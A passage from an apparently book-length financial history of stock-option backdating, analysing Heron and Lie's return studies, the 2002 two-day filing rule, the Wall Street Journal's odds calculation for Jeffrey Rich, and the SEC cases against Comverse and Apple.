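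Economic consultants Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues object that the benchmark behind such tests assumes an honest company grants options on random dates, when real boards have reasons for meeting when they do. A board that always makes grants just after quarterly results, for instance, might show unusual abnormal returns without choosing any dates afterwards. The objection is weaker against the argument from market returns, because an ordinary reason for choosing a date could explain those returns only if it were connected with what the market did next.

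Lie could not say how much of the V came from hindsight. Someone who looks only at past prices should respond equally to a 1% movement whether it came from the market or from the company, whereas inside knowledge should strengthen only the response to company-specific returns. For unscheduled grants, the coefficient on abnormal returns after the grant is larger than the one on predicted returns (5.322 against 3.545), but before the grant it is smaller in size (2.417 against 3.625). The p-values imply a standard error of about 1.2 for each predicted-return coefficient, so these differences could be due to chance. The figures are compatible with Lie's suggestion that hindsight might explain the entire pattern, but also with inside knowledge explaining a substantial share of it. In their next study, Heron and Lie used the August 2002 change in the filing deadline to investigate the size of that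 share.

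## The two-day filing rule of 2002 as a test of backdating

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Most of it dealt with company accounting and auditing, but section 403 shortened the deadline for executives, directors and large shareholders to report changes in their holdings in the company. From 29 August, they had to file within two business days. This removed most of the time in which a company could look back for a low share price, but did not change what executives knew about their own businesses. The V-shaped pattern in returns should therefore have shrunk if hindsight had caused it, and continued much as before if inside knowledge had.

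### What changed on 29 August 2002

The act shortened the deadline for Form 4, but it would have missed many option grants because SEC rules let executives report them on the yearly Form 5 instead. The SEC closed this gap with a final rule in the Federal Register (2002) that required executives to report these grants on Form 4. The rule also covered repricings and options that a company cancelled and regranted. For a grant dated Tuesday 3 September 2002, the form was due by 5:30 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday 5 September. The SEC allowed extra time only for certain prearranged trades and benefit-plan transfers in which the insider does not choose the day.

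Heron and Lie note that the SEC released each form the day after receiving it, and that a company with a website had to post the information there by the end of the business day after the filing. Electronic filing became compulsory on 30 June 2003.

The two-day deadline runs from the grant date stated on the form, so a company could still state a false date. But a company that backdated a grant by three weeks would now be filing almost three weeks late, and anyone could see the delay by comparing the stated date with the filing date.

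### How far the deadline cut the possible gain

A simple model gives a sense of what the lost time was worth. It is an illustration and not an estimate from real grants. Suppose a share price moves at random each day, with no trend, and the daily moves follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The company looks back from today over the last n closing prices and dates the grant to the lowest of them, or to today if none is lower. On average, the exercise price then falls short of today's price by

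expected gain = s ÷ √(2π) × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n)

With n = 1, the company chooses between today's price and yesterday's. Half the time the price has fallen since yesterday, so choosing yesterday's price gains nothing. Otherwise, the gain is the day's rise. The average gain is s ÷ √(2π), or about 0.4 × s.

For longer look-backs, the expected gain follows from Spitzer's identity, a theorem about random walks. The gain equals the sum, from k = 1 to n, of the average k-day rise divided by k, where any fall counts as a rise of zero. A k-day move has a standard deviation of s√k, so the average rise is s√k ÷ √(2π). Dividing by k gives s ÷ √(2π) × 1/√k, the kth term of the formula.

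The earlier coin-toss example, with three closing prices and moves of $1, is small enough to check by hand. On the third day, the four price paths give gains of $2, $0, $1 and $0 over the lowest close, an average of $0.75. The theorem gives the same result by adding the average one-day rise to half the average two-day rise. Both averages are $0.50 (the two-day rise is $2 in one case out of four), so the total is $0.50 + $0.25 = $0.75.

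The table shows the formula's results for two levels of daily volatility. The last column gives the gain on 100,000 options when the share price is $30 and s is 3%.

| Days of look-back | s = 3% | s = 5% | Gain on 100,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | $36,000 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.4% | $61,000 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.4% | $116,000 |
| 20 | 9.1% | 15.2% | $273,000 |

These volatilities are realistic. In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie (2009) split grants from before the rule into three roughly equal groups by daily volatility, with cutoffs at 3% and 5%.

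Each extra day of look-back adds less than the one before, so the first two days provide a disproportionate share of the gain. A company that obeys the deadline can still get between a fifth and a quarter of what a 20-day look-back would bring. Even if backdating had been the only cause of the V-shaped price pattern, some of the pattern should have survived the rule. Real share prices also make more extreme moves than a bell curve would produce, and a careful backdater might avoid the lowest day.

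### Returns before and after the rule

Heron and Lie collected 3,735 option grants to chief executives, dated between 29 August 2002 and 30 November 2004, from forms filed with the SEC. They kept only at-the-money grants and left out any that fell within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's grant. The earlier grants came from Lie's first study, which covered only the larger companies in the ExecuComp database, so Heron and Lie compared those grants with the 1,578 later ones at companies in that database. They calculated abnormal returns with the same three-factor model as before.

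| Average abnormal return | January 2000 to 28 August 2002 (1,647 grants) | 29 August 2002 to November 2004 (1,578 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days up to the grant | −5.61% | −1.03% |
| Grant date | −0.80% | −0.26% |
| Next day | 1.26% | 0.27% |
| 5 days after | 2.52% | 0.56% |
| 30 days after | 3.67% | 0.99% |

The next-day return fell by almost 80%, and the whole V shrank by about as much. Differences this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Narayanan and Seyhun found a smaller drop in a much larger sample of grants. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the average return in the 30 days after a grant fell from 3.4% before the act to 1.6% after it.

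Smaller companies may account for part of that gap. At companies outside ExecuComp, Heron and Lie found that shares still rose 3.85% in the 30 days after a grant under the new rule, as much as larger companies' shares had risen under the old one. They thought the greater volatility of small companies' shares might explain this. They had no figures for these companies from before August 2002, so the rule may have reduced the rise there too, from a higher starting point.

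Heron and Lie argued that a filing deadline gives executives no reason to stop timing grants ahead of good news or managing the news itself. They concluded that backdating had produced most of the earlier pattern. The before-and-after comparison is weak support for this on its own, because much else changed in 2002. After Enron, executives had reason to be careful about anything that looked like self-dealing. The large price swings of the dot-com years were also ending, and calmer prices would have shrunk the V-shaped pattern whatever its cause.

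### Late filings and larger gains

Heron and Lie therefore ran a second test using only grants made under the new rule. If backdating had continued, the V should deepen with the reporting lag, because a longer lag leaves more time to look back. They grouped the 3,735 grants by the number of trading days between the grant and the filing. P-values are in brackets.

| Filed after | Grants | 30 days up to the grant | 5 days after | 30 days after |
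|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day or less | 670 | −0.35% (0.650) | 0.49% (0.101) | 0.27% (0.724) |
| Two days | 1,857 | −1.18% (0.020) | 1.25% (<0.001) | 1.85% (<0.001) |
| Three days | 546 | −1.81% (0.031) | 1.61% (<0.001) | 2.57% (0.001) |
| More than three days | 663 | −3.14% (<0.001) | 3.45% (<0.001) | 7.31% (<0.001) |

The pattern is absent when companies filed at once and grows stronger with each longer filing delay in the table. The near-zero return before promptly filed grants also counts against a more innocent explanation, that boards like to grant options after the share price has dropped.

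The timing of the rise also fits backdating. Someone who picks a grant date in hindsight knows prices only up to the day of filing, so backdating can produce unusual returns up to that day but not after it. When companies filed on the third day, their shares gained 0.78%, 0.43% and 0.31% on the three days up to the filing, then 0.06% and 0.03% on the next two. When companies took longer than three days to file, the rise continued for weeks.

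About 21% of the grants missed the two-day deadline. About three-quarters of the grants in the three-day row met it, reaching the SEC within two days of the date on the form. They are in that row because Heron and Lie counted from the previous day when that day's close was the exercise price.

Companies had little to fear from filing late. They had to list late filers in their proxy statements and annual reports, but Alan Dye, a lawyer who specialized in these rules, wrote in 2005 that the SEC had not pursued anyone solely for late filing since 2001. Even so, the share of grants filed on time rose from 66% in the last four months of 2002 to 87% in 2005, according to Heron and Lie. They were surprised that so many were still late even though the SEC had put the forms online.

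The filings suggest that the company usually set the timing of late reports. Forgetful executives could also explain the delays, but one executive's forgetfulness would not have delayed colleagues' filings. In Heron and Lie's sample, four in five grants to a chief executive were dated the same day as a grant to at least one colleague, and in 91% of those cases the colleagues filed on the same day as the chief executive. Even when the chief executive filed at least ten days late, the colleagues filed on the same day in 78% of cases.

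Trading volume also suggests that companies picked grant dates for their price movements. On the stated grant date and the day after, volume was roughly 10% above normal, although outsiders could not yet have read about the grant. Yermack had found no unusual trading around grants from the early 1990s. Heron and Lie argue that heavy trading accompanies large price moves, and that a company searching for a low price tends to pick a day near one.

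A late filing suggests that a grant was manipulated but does not prove it. Using a rough method that compares returns before and after each grant, Heron and Lie estimated in 2009 that companies had manipulated 19.9% of the unscheduled, at-the-money grants they filed late and 7.0% of those they filed on time. So about four in five late grants were probably honest. Because companies filed far more grants on time than late, these estimates imply slightly more manipulated grants among the on-time filings (about 350 of 5,002) than among the late ones (about 300 of 1,492). Checking only the late filings would have missed about half of the manipulated grants, though the gains on those filed on time were smaller.

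### Narayanan and Seyhun on lags and forward-dating

M. P. Narayanan and Nejat Seyhun, finance professors at the University of Michigan, developed the reporting-lag test independently. In a 2005 working paper, which Heron and Lie describe, they applied it mostly to the years before the rule, when the average lag was 170 days. They counted "reversals", in which a stock's abnormal return was negative in the ten days before the grant and positive in the ten days after. Reversals occurred around 28% of grants with lags of up to 25 days, 32% of those with lags of 26 to 125 days, and 34% of those with longer lags. If the two signs were independent coin tosses, the figure would be 25%.

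The differences are small, but under the old rules even the group with the shortest lags had up to 25 days to look back. By the formula above, most of the benefit of a longer look-back comes early, so comparing long lags with very long ones is a weak test. The two-day rule allowed a stronger test by creating a large group of companies with almost no time to look back.

Their next study covered more than 638,000 grants to officers and directors from August 2002 to the end of 2004. Nearly a quarter were filed late, and about 10% were more than a month late, according to the University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*. The average lag fell from nearly 18 days in 2002 to just over eight in 2004. Returns again rose with the filing delay. Accounting Today's *Study* reported that in an earlier version, with 569,000 grants, shares gained 1.5% after promptly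 filed grants and 3.5% when the company took up to 22 days to file.

The largest returns followed big grants that companies filed more than a month late. Shares rose about 15% in the 30 days after late-filed grants of 100,000 to 500,000 options, and about 25% after larger ones, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Of the companies that made these awards, 58% had a market value below $100 million. Only 28% of the awards fell in the same month as a grant the year before, compared with 51% in the whole sample.

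Forward-dating is harder to detect, because the executive can report the chosen date promptly. Narayanan and Seyhun looked for it among the grants that companies had filed on time. Suppose the board approves a grant on a Monday while the share price is falling. The price reaches a low on Wednesday and rises on Thursday and Friday. The executive, now fairly confident that the low has passed, names Wednesday as the grant date and files on Friday, two business days later.

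If executives backdate grants even in punctual filings, companies should use the full two days more often when the price has been falling before the grant, and the price should tend to rise afterwards. Narayanan and Seyhun found both patterns.

These findings are stronger evidence of hindsight than of forward-dating. If the board in the example had met on Friday instead of Monday, and the company had then written Wednesday on the form, the filing and the share prices would have been identical, but the company would have been backdating. The two practices differ only in the decision date, which the forms omit. Heron and Lie interpreted the same kind of evidence, the V around grants filed on the second day, as backdating.

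The deadline may limit backdating more than forward-dating. A backdater who files on time can choose only among prices from the last two days, which is worth about 2% on average at a daily volatility of 3%. A forward-dater can wait for an unusually sharp two-day rebound before filing, and so may gain more while still meeting the deadline. Narayanan and Seyhun therefore wanted the deadline strictly enforced and options granted only on dates fixed in advance. Heron and Lie proposed that companies file on the grant date or the day after. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Reports on Stock Options Backdating* included both same-day filing and compulsory scheduling among the choices for Congress.

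### Were late filers simply different companies?

Heron and Lie accepted that greater caution after Enron might have contributed to the overall decline, but argued that it could not explain the differences among grants made after 2002, since companies that filed in one day and companies that filed in ten operated in the same climate. For the same reason, calmer markets cannot explain those differences either.

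The comparison by reporting lag has its own weakness because companies chose when to file. Heron and Lie showed in 2009 that late filers were smaller and had been public for less time. Such companies might have a deeper V for reasons unrelated to the delay, such as more volatile share prices or boards that let executives time grants ahead of good news.

The 2009 study addressed part of this objection with a regression on 18,899 grants. The outcome was the share's return in the 20 days after the grant minus its return in the 20 days before, so a deeper V gives a higher number. The regression controlled for company size, years since the company went public, volatility, grant size, year and whether the company was in technology. With these controls, the difference in returns was 4.4 percentage points larger for late grants than for those filed on the second day (p < 0.001).

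In the same regression, the difference in returns was only 0.4 points smaller for grants filed within one day than for those filed on the second day, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.549). A 20-day window is poorly suited to detecting backdating of at most two days, because 18 of the days on each side add only noise. Still, the evidence that late filers backdated is much stronger than the evidence that companies filing on the last permitted day did.

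A regression cannot control for traits that nobody measured, such as a pliant board. Returns around the filing date help because each company serves as its own comparison. If late filers were merely better at granting options ahead of good news, some of that news should have arrived after the filing. Heron and Lie found that the shares of companies that took more than three days to file moved by −0.24% on the filing date and by −0.14%, 0.46% and −0.15% on the next three days. None of these returns differs significantly from zero. The shares had risen strongly after the stated grant date and then levelled off at about the time of filing, as they would if companies had chosen the grant date just before they filed.

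### The rise that backdating cannot explain

One result did not fit the backdating explanation. When companies filed on the second day, their shares also rose 0.26% on the third (p = 0.002). The SEC already had the form by then, so nobody could have used the third day's price to choose the grant date.

Heron and Lie offered two explanations. The first was that investors who had read the earlier research may have bought shares when they learned of a new grant on the third day, when the public could first see the filing. But Heron and Lie acknowledged that trading volume was normal that day. The second was chance. They had examined four groups of companies on four days each, and this was the only one of the 16 averages to pass their 1% threshold. Chance is plausible but not fully convincing, because if all 16 true averages were zero, a p-value as low as 0.002 would appear among them only about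 3% of the time.

A third possibility is that some companies really were granting options ahead of good news. Sen (2008), in *The Returns to Spring-loading*, tested for this by measuring returns from the day the SEC received the form rather than from the grant date. Companies cannot backdate the day of receipt, so backdating cannot produce abnormal returns measured from it. The sample ran from August 2002 to October 2007. After unexpected grants, meaning those more than 15 days from the anniversary of an earlier one, shares beat comparable shares by 1.09% over 22 trading days and 1.79% over 50. When the filing came shortly before an earnings announcement, the 22-day figure was 2.12%.

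Heron and Lie had found almost no sign of such a rise, but their test was unlikely to detect one because they looked for significant returns on single days after the filing. Sen's 1.09% averages 0.05% a day, which is less than the standard error of about 0.06% on one day's average return in Heron and Lie's full sample. The prompt filers' returns don't rule out spring-loading either. Their 30-day return of 0.27% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 1.8%.

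Sen's results therefore undermine Heron and Lie's boldest claim, that backdating explained "most, if not all" of the pattern before August 2002, but support the reasoning behind their more modest one. Heron and Lie had assumed that the filing rule gave companies no reason to stop spring-loading. That assumption would fail if disclosing a grant within days alerted investors to coming good news and exposed the practice. Sen found that share prices moved by only 0.22% in the two days after a filing and rose only later, so investors were paying little attention. The rise over the 50 days after a filing averaged 2.35% until March 2006, when press coverage made option timing notorious, and 0.32% from then on.

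At the larger companies, the 30-day rise after a grant fell from 3.67% before the August 2002 rule to 0.99% after it, and part of that 0.99% came from late filers and two-day look-backs. If spring-loading continued at the same rate after the rule, it could account for at most about a quarter of the original rise, and dates chosen in hindsight would account for most of the rest. This limit is less certain because markets were calmer after the rule, which would have reduced the returns from spring-loading too.

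## How the scandal became public and what the Journal's odds meant

The academic tests covered thousands of grants at once and did not identify any companies. The scandal began when regulators and reporters examined individual companies.

The SEC's June 2003 complaint against Peregrine Systems, a San Diego software company, mainly concerned sham sales and other tricks that had inflated revenue (SEC, 2003). Only one paragraph dealt with Peregrine's practice of pricing options at the lowest share price between board meetings, which its outside auditors at the time knew about. The SEC based its case on the company's procedures and needed no statistics.

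Mercury Interactive, another Californian software company, was next. It announced in July 2005 that the SEC had been conducting an informal inquiry since the previous November, according to *Mercury, SEC Eye Option Grants* (2005). Buckman, Maremont and Richardson (2005) reported in *Mercury Interactive Executives Resign in Wake of Probe* that the company then found 49 cases in which the reported grant date differed from the date Mercury appeared to have made the grant. The share price was almost always lower on the reported date. These cases made up the "overwhelming majority" of its grants from January 1996 to April 2002. The chief executive, finance chief and general counsel resigned, and the shares fell 27% in a day.

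Mercury apparently stopped picking favorable dates in about April 2002, four months before the two-day filing rule, so the rule cannot have ended the practice there. Although Mercury's new chief executive believed that 30 to 40 other Silicon Valley companies had received SEC inquiries about their option accounting, the Wall Street Journal ran the story on page A7.

### What set the SEC going

The Mercury case was the first publicly known result of a wider SEC sweep, according to *Senior Managers Lose Jobs Over Option Grant Date Practices* (2005). The SEC's enforcement director, Stephen Cutler, had mentioned the sweep in a speech well over a year earlier. Lie told Stecklow that he sent the SEC his paper in 2004 and received a reply calling it interesting.

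Cox told the Senate that the SEC had worked with Lie and other academics on market data that gave "the first clues something fishy was going on". Forelle and Bandler wrote that academic research had largely prompted the SEC's interest. Bickley and Shorter saw this as a possible weakness at the SEC. By their count, it was the third time in just over a decade that outsiders had alerted the agency to widespread misconduct, after price rigging by Nasdaq dealers and trading abuses in mutual funds.

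In all these accounts, the research prompted the inquiry. Cox also described the Peregrine case, in which the SEC had filed its complaint a year before Lie sent his paper. Perhaps the SEC learned from Peregrine how a company could pick dates in hindsight, and from the research that many companies might be doing it.

### How the Journal ranked the grant dates

On 18 March 2006, the Journal ran "The Perfect Payday", its article on backdating, on the front page. Forelle and Bandler understood that the SEC was then looking at about a dozen companies. By September, Cox put the number at more than 100. Columbia Journalism Review's *Dang, That's Good* (2007) says that there had been no restatements or forced departures when the article appeared. That overlooks Mercury, but the reporters took a risk by printing odds they had calculated themselves.

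The Journal's reporters asked Lie for a list of companies whose shares had risen sharply after option grants. For several of these companies, they examined every grant to the top executive from roughly 1995 to mid-2002 and calculated how much the share price rose over the 20 trading days after each one. They did the same for every other trading day of that year, about 252 in all, and ranked the days from largest gain to smallest.

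Jeffrey Rich of Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), a Dallas company that handled paperwork for businesses and governments, had a grant dated 8 October 1998. The shares had fallen 28% in the 20 trading days before that date and rose 60% in the 20 days after it. No other day in 1998 preceded such a large gain, so the grant ranked first. Rich's six grants had these ranks:

| Year | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
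|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The reporters ranked days by how much the stock price rose afterward, because a committee that sees a price has fallen still cannot know it is about to recover. The 20-day period was arbitrary, but Lie and Yermack considered it reasonable because ordinary price movements over a period as long as a year would obscure the effect of backdating by a few days or weeks.

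### Reconstructing "one in 300 billion"

The Journal put the odds of Rich's pattern arising by chance at about one in 300 billion. It described its method but did not publish the count used to calculate them. The reconstruction below gives almost the same odds.

If each grant falls on a random day, independently of the others, any particular sequence of six ranks has a probability of 1 in 252⁶, or about 1 in 256 trillion. An unremarkable sequence such as 97, 14, 203, 61, 180, 122 is just as improbable as Rich's, so the low probability of his exact sequence is not evidence of backdating. Judging whether chance could explain his grants requires counting all the sequences at least as favorable as his.

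Sorted from best to worst, Rich's ranks are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. Another sequence is at least as favorable if, sorted the same way, each of its ranks is no worse than Rich's rank in the same position. Such a sequence has at least two 1s, at most two ranks worse than 2, at most one 4, and nothing worse than 4. The table counts the sequences that qualify.

| Ranks worse than 2 | Ways to place them among the six grants | Ways to fill the other places with 1s and 2s, including at least two 1s | Sequences |
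|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 57 | 57 |
| One 3 | 6 | 26 | 156 |
| One 4 | 6 | 26 | 156 |
| Two 3s | 15 | 11 | 165 |
| One 3 and one 4 | 30 | 11 | 330 |
| Total | | | 864 |

In the first row, for example, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill six places with 1s and 2s. One of these has no 1s and six have a single 1, which leaves 57. The probability is therefore

864 ÷ 252⁶ ≈ 1 in 296 billion.

This also fits the Journal's remark that Rich's pattern was less likely than 38 heads in a row, which has odds of 1 in 275 billion.

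The figure of 864 counts sequences that match or beat Rich's six ranks in any order. Multiplying the ranks together would give 48 sequences, and odds of about 1 in 5 trillion, because it counts only sequences that match or beat his rank in each particular year.

Yermack reviewed the method for the Journal and warned against treating the odds as precise, because they depend on how one decides which dates are more favorable. *Just Lucky?*, a paper proposing a statistical test for individual companies, later identified a flaw in the Journal's calculation and gave experimental evidence that the flaw could distort the odds.

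The reconstructed count has its own weakness, because it understates how often random dating would produce odds as long as Rich's. Suppose an executive had five grants on first-ranked days and one on a day ranked 144th. Only 859 sequences are at least as favorable, so the method would give this one slightly longer odds than Rich's. Yet neither sequence is counted in the other's total, because each ranks better on some grants and worse on others. In all, 4,508 sequences would receive odds at least as long as Rich's, so random dating would produce such a result about once in 57 billion times, roughly five times as often as the published figure implies.

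The Journal estimated that Rich would have made about 15% less if his grants had been priced at each year's average share price. Most of his gain came from the general rise in ACS shares, so the long odds do not mean that the timing made him a fortune.

### Allowing for the search

The Journal chose its companies from a list of those whose shares had risen after option grants, then tested whether those rises were unusual. Some companies in any large group will look suspicious by luck, and choosing companies this way tends to pick them out.

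A simple correction is to multiply each probability by the number of companies the search could have picked. *Dang, That’s Good* puts the 140 companies investigated at less than 3% of all public companies, which implies about 5,000 in total. The right-hand column shows the approximate odds that at least one of 5,000 companies would produce such an extreme result if all granted options on random days.

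| Executive and company | Journal's odds for that executive | Odds for at least one of 5,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Rich, ACS | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 60 million |
| Louis Tomasetta, Vitesse Semiconductor | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Kobi Alexander, Comverse Technology | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 1.2 million |
| William McGuire, UnitedHealth | 1 in 200 million or longer | 1 in 40,000 or longer |
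| Robert Therrien, Brooks Automation | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,800 |

The correction matters most for Therrien. If the scoring problem exaggerated his odds as much as Rich's, the last figure would become about 1 in 350, which is still unlikely but much more likely than 1 in 9 million. For Rich, no reasonable correction makes random dating believable. Even if the reporters had tried ten different periods instead of only 20 days and kept the most striking result, the odds would shorten by a factor of ten at most.

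### Grants made on dips

Rich called his dates "blind luck", but an ACS spokeswoman said, "We did grant options when there was a natural dip in the stock price." A director who oversaw Rich's grants also said the committee would grant options when it thought the stock price was low. A UnitedHealth director said a depressed share price had prompted the board to finish negotiating McGuire's contract and award the October 1999 grant.

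In *Misconceptions about Backdating and Probability*, Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues at the consulting firm NERA objected to using random dates as a benchmark, partly because a company may prefer to grant options when it thinks its shares are undervalued. If it is sometimes right, its shares will do better after grants than after random days, even if no grant dates were falsified.

The NERA economists also suggested that share prices might rise after a grant because investors buy on the news, according to an extract in *Backdating of Options* (2007). This cannot explain the rise in the 20 trading days after Rich's 1998 grant, because ACS did not report the grant to the SEC until ten months after the stated date and investors did not yet know about it.

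Granting on dips is a more serious alternative. As a rough calculation, suppose a company spots dips so well that it is ten times as likely as chance to choose each of the year's four best days. It would then pick one of the four 16% of the time, instead of 1.6%. All 864 sequences in the count consist only of ranks 1 to 4, so each sequence becomes ten times as likely for every one of the six grants, or a million times as likely overall. The odds go from 1 in 296 billion to 1 in 296,000. If 5,000 companies all had this skill, the odds that at least one would match Rich's pattern would be about 1 in 59.

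Because of this objection, the figure of one in 300 billion cannot be used to measure how suspicious the pattern is. The pattern is still unusual, though, because granting options on dips would produce it only if the committee were remarkably good at recognizing the bottom of a dip. In early October 1998, the ACS committee could have seen that the shares had dropped a long way, but not that they were about to rise 60%, and it would have had much the same reason to grant options on other days of the slide. The Journal accepted that granting on dips could explain results that differed somewhat from chance, but not such consistent rises.

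Heron and Lie found no V-shaped price pattern around grants filed within one day, which suggests that boards in general were not skilled at granting options at the bottom of dips. Because this result is an average over 670 grants, it cannot rule out that a few companies were.

### Why the odds are not the probability of innocence

Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, repeated the Journal's figure in September 2006, saying that the odds of Rich's pattern "happening by chance were around one in 300 billion" (hearing transcript, Senate Banking Committee, *Stock Options Backdating*, 2009). That is a fair description if "by chance" means that the dates were random, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the dates had only a one in 300 billion probability of being honest.

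The Journal's figure is the probability of the pattern if the dates were random. The probability of innocence given the pattern is a different quantity, which depends on how common each possible explanation was to begin with and how often each would produce such a pattern.

The next table uses invented proportions for a billion imaginary companies. The companies that grant options when their stock price dips have the tenfold skill described above. The backdaters' grants fall on one of the year's four best days half the time.

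| How the company sets dates | Companies | Chance of a pattern as good as Rich's | Companies with such a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random days | 800 million | 1 in 296 billion | Practically none |
| Honestly, on dips | 100 million | 1 in 296,000 | About 340 |
| Backdating | 100 million | 1 in 303 | About 330,000 |

On these assumptions, about one in 1,000 companies with such a pattern is honest. If only 1% of companies backdate and half skillfully grant options on dips in the share price, about one in 20 is honest. In both cases, almost none of the honest companies with the pattern chose days at random, so it would make no practical difference if the odds of random dating producing it were one in 300 million instead of one in 300 billion.

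Spring-loading is another possible explanation, and it requires no false date. Forelle and Bandler thought it less likely, partly because no obvious news had closely followed the grants at many of the companies. The ranks alone cannot rule it out, because they show only that Rich's dates were very unlikely to be random, not who chose them or when.

### From a suspicious pattern to evidence about one company

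Even a long run of well-timed grants can only make false dates likely, whereas documents can address a date directly.

Therrien had the shortest odds of the five executives in the earlier table, but the paperwork for one of his grants was the most revealing. Brooks, a semiconductor equipment maker, said it had granted him 233,000 options on 31 May 2000. Its shares fell more than 20% that day, to $39.75, and rose more than 30% the next. On 7 June, Brooks sent the SEC a report, signed by Therrien, that listed his other option transactions from 31 May but not this grant. The grant first appeared in an August filing.

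The omission could be a clerical mistake, or the grant may not yet have existed on 7 June. Either way, the omission is evidence independent of the price pattern. Two directors on the committee that oversaw Therrien's grants also received 20,000 options each at $39.75. Brooks normally gave directors options only in July, and by that year's July grant the price was $61.75. The earlier date therefore gave each director a $440,000 advantage over a July grant of the same size.

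When the reporters questioned Comverse, the company first told them that all its grants had complied with the law. A week later, it announced that its board was reviewing the stated grant dates, and it soon said that it expected to restate past results. One director said the board had noticed that Alexander's eight grants from 1994 to 2001 fell in six different months, but that management had assured the directors there were valid reasons for this.

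The SEC also used market data as a guide to where to look. Cox said detective work and the agency's own economic research had turned "mere evidentiary threads into solid leads".

Researchers at the Bauer College of Business later searched for suspicious companies more systematically. According to Akin Gump's *Stock Option Backdating*, they screened more than 4,000 public companies and labeled 141 as having a high probability of backdating. Of these, 92 had not been publicly linked to the practice. The other 49 had, and they made up 35% of the flagged companies, whereas fewer than 3% of all public companies had come under investigation. The overlap suggests that the screen detected real backdating, but it is not independent confirmation, because reporters and regulators had also used price patterns to decide where to look. The 92 companies could have been backdaters that had escaped notice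 or honest companies with lucky grant dates. The researchers gave their list to the SEC, which could demand the documents needed to tell them apart.

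## How dates were falsified and what investigations and courts established

To backdate a grant, someone at the company had to draw up an approval with the earlier date, get it signed, and hide the real date from the auditors. Investigators used the emails, drafts and computer records left behind to work out when companies had actually made their grants.

### Written consents "as of" an earlier day

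According to an SEC complaint filed in August 2006, Comverse Technology backdated at least 26 grants between 1991 and 2001. Its chief executive, Kobi Alexander, who was among the five in the Journal's ranking, looked back over the share price and picked a day when it had been low. From 1998 the finance chief, David Kreinberg, helped him choose. The general counsel, William Sorin, or an assistant then sent the compensation committee a form for approving the grant "as of" that day. The committee members signed their copies but did not date them.

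Comverse's bylaws required every member to sign this kind of approval, so the decision date was the day the last member signed. The signatures were undated, so the SEC had to narrow down that day from other records. The members could not have signed before Sorin sent out the forms, and the assistant usually began entering a grant in the company's option software after the signed forms came back. The table applies these limits to Comverse's seven company-wide grants. The discount is the number of options multiplied by the rise in the share price between the two dates.

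| Stated grant date | Exercise price | Date from other records | Share price then | Total discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 1996 | $23.75 | 10 September 1996 (first software entries) | $36.50 | $6 million |
| 28 May 1997 | $44.25 | 16 June 1997 (forms sent) | $45.75 | $1 million |
| 27 January 1998 | $31.25 | 19 February 1998 (forms sent) | $45.31 | $44 million |
| 9 October 1998 | $30.00 | 15 October 1998 (forms sent) | $36.50 | $5 million |
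| 18 October 1999 | $93.00 | 23 November 1999 (forms sent) | $127.06 | $131 million |
| 30 November 2000 | $85.00 | 2 March 2001 (forms sent) | $76.06 | None |
| 22 October 2001 | $16.05 | 18 December 2001 (a member signed) | $20.77 | $45 million |

The discounts come to about $230 million. The grant dated 30 November 2000 is unusual because its options were no longer in the money when the committee could first approve it. Alexander and Kreinberg chose the date around 13 December, when the share price had climbed to $112.12, but Sorin did not send out the forms until March, and by then the price had fallen below $85. A test based on share returns would still count the grant as well timed, because its date was chosen in hindsight.

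Emails were the most direct evidence. On 9 May 2001, Kreinberg wrote to Sorin and the assistant that another grant should be dated 9 April, at $52.97. The forms went out the next day, when the share price was $74. In a different case, Alexander had promised a recruit options at $76.125. To keep that promise, Kreinberg asked the assistant for the latest day on which the share had closed at that price. The grant was dated 11 August 2000, the nearest match, although the recruit did not join until September.

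The SEC also noted that six of the seven company-wide grants fell at or near the lowest price of the quarter or year, and it quoted the Journal's odds. These figures supported its case, but the emails, mailing dates and software entries showed what happened with each grant. The statistics had mattered more at the start, when they led the Journal to Comverse.

Apple used a similar method in early 2001 for a grant of 4.8 million options to six executives. The SEC described the grant in an April 2007 complaint against Nancy Heinen, the former general counsel, and Fred Anderson, the former finance chief. Both settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the SEC's account was never tested at trial.

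On 30 January 2001, Heinen sent the chief executive, Steve Jobs, a list of January's closing prices. She suggested dating the grant 10 January, when Apple's shares closed at $16.56. That was the day after his speech at the Macworld trade show. The price was lower on 2 January, at $14.88, but she warned that a date before the Macworld announcements could look improper. They settled on 17 January, at $16.81. A company lawyer drafted a consent with that "effective date", and Heinen had the signed copies by 7 February, when the shares closed at $20.75. Apple failed to record an expense of $18.9 million, which is the $3.94 difference between the 17 January and 7 February prices multiplied by 4.8 million options.

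A search for grants dated on the day with the month's lowest share price would have missed this one. Heinen's email shows why a careful backdater might give up some of the gain, since choosing the lowest price could arouse suspicion.

### Minutes of meetings that never took place

Apple's board did approve a grant to Jobs on 29 August 2001, giving him 7.5 million options at that day's price of $17.83. Jobs disliked the vesting schedule, and negotiations continued until 18 December, when Apple's shares closed at $21.01. By then Apple had missed the deadline for reporting the August grant to the SEC and had not told its auditors about it, although its fiscal year had ended in September.

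According to the SEC, Heinen realized that the August date was no longer defensible. She sent the chair of the compensation committee three months of closing prices and suggested a day when the committee had held a telephone call. The new date was 19 October, when the stock had closed at $18.30. In January 2002, her staff wrote minutes of a special board meeting on that day, at which the directors had supposedly approved the grant, but no such meeting had taken place. Heinen signed the minutes and a certificate that was dated 2 November 2001 but written about two months later.

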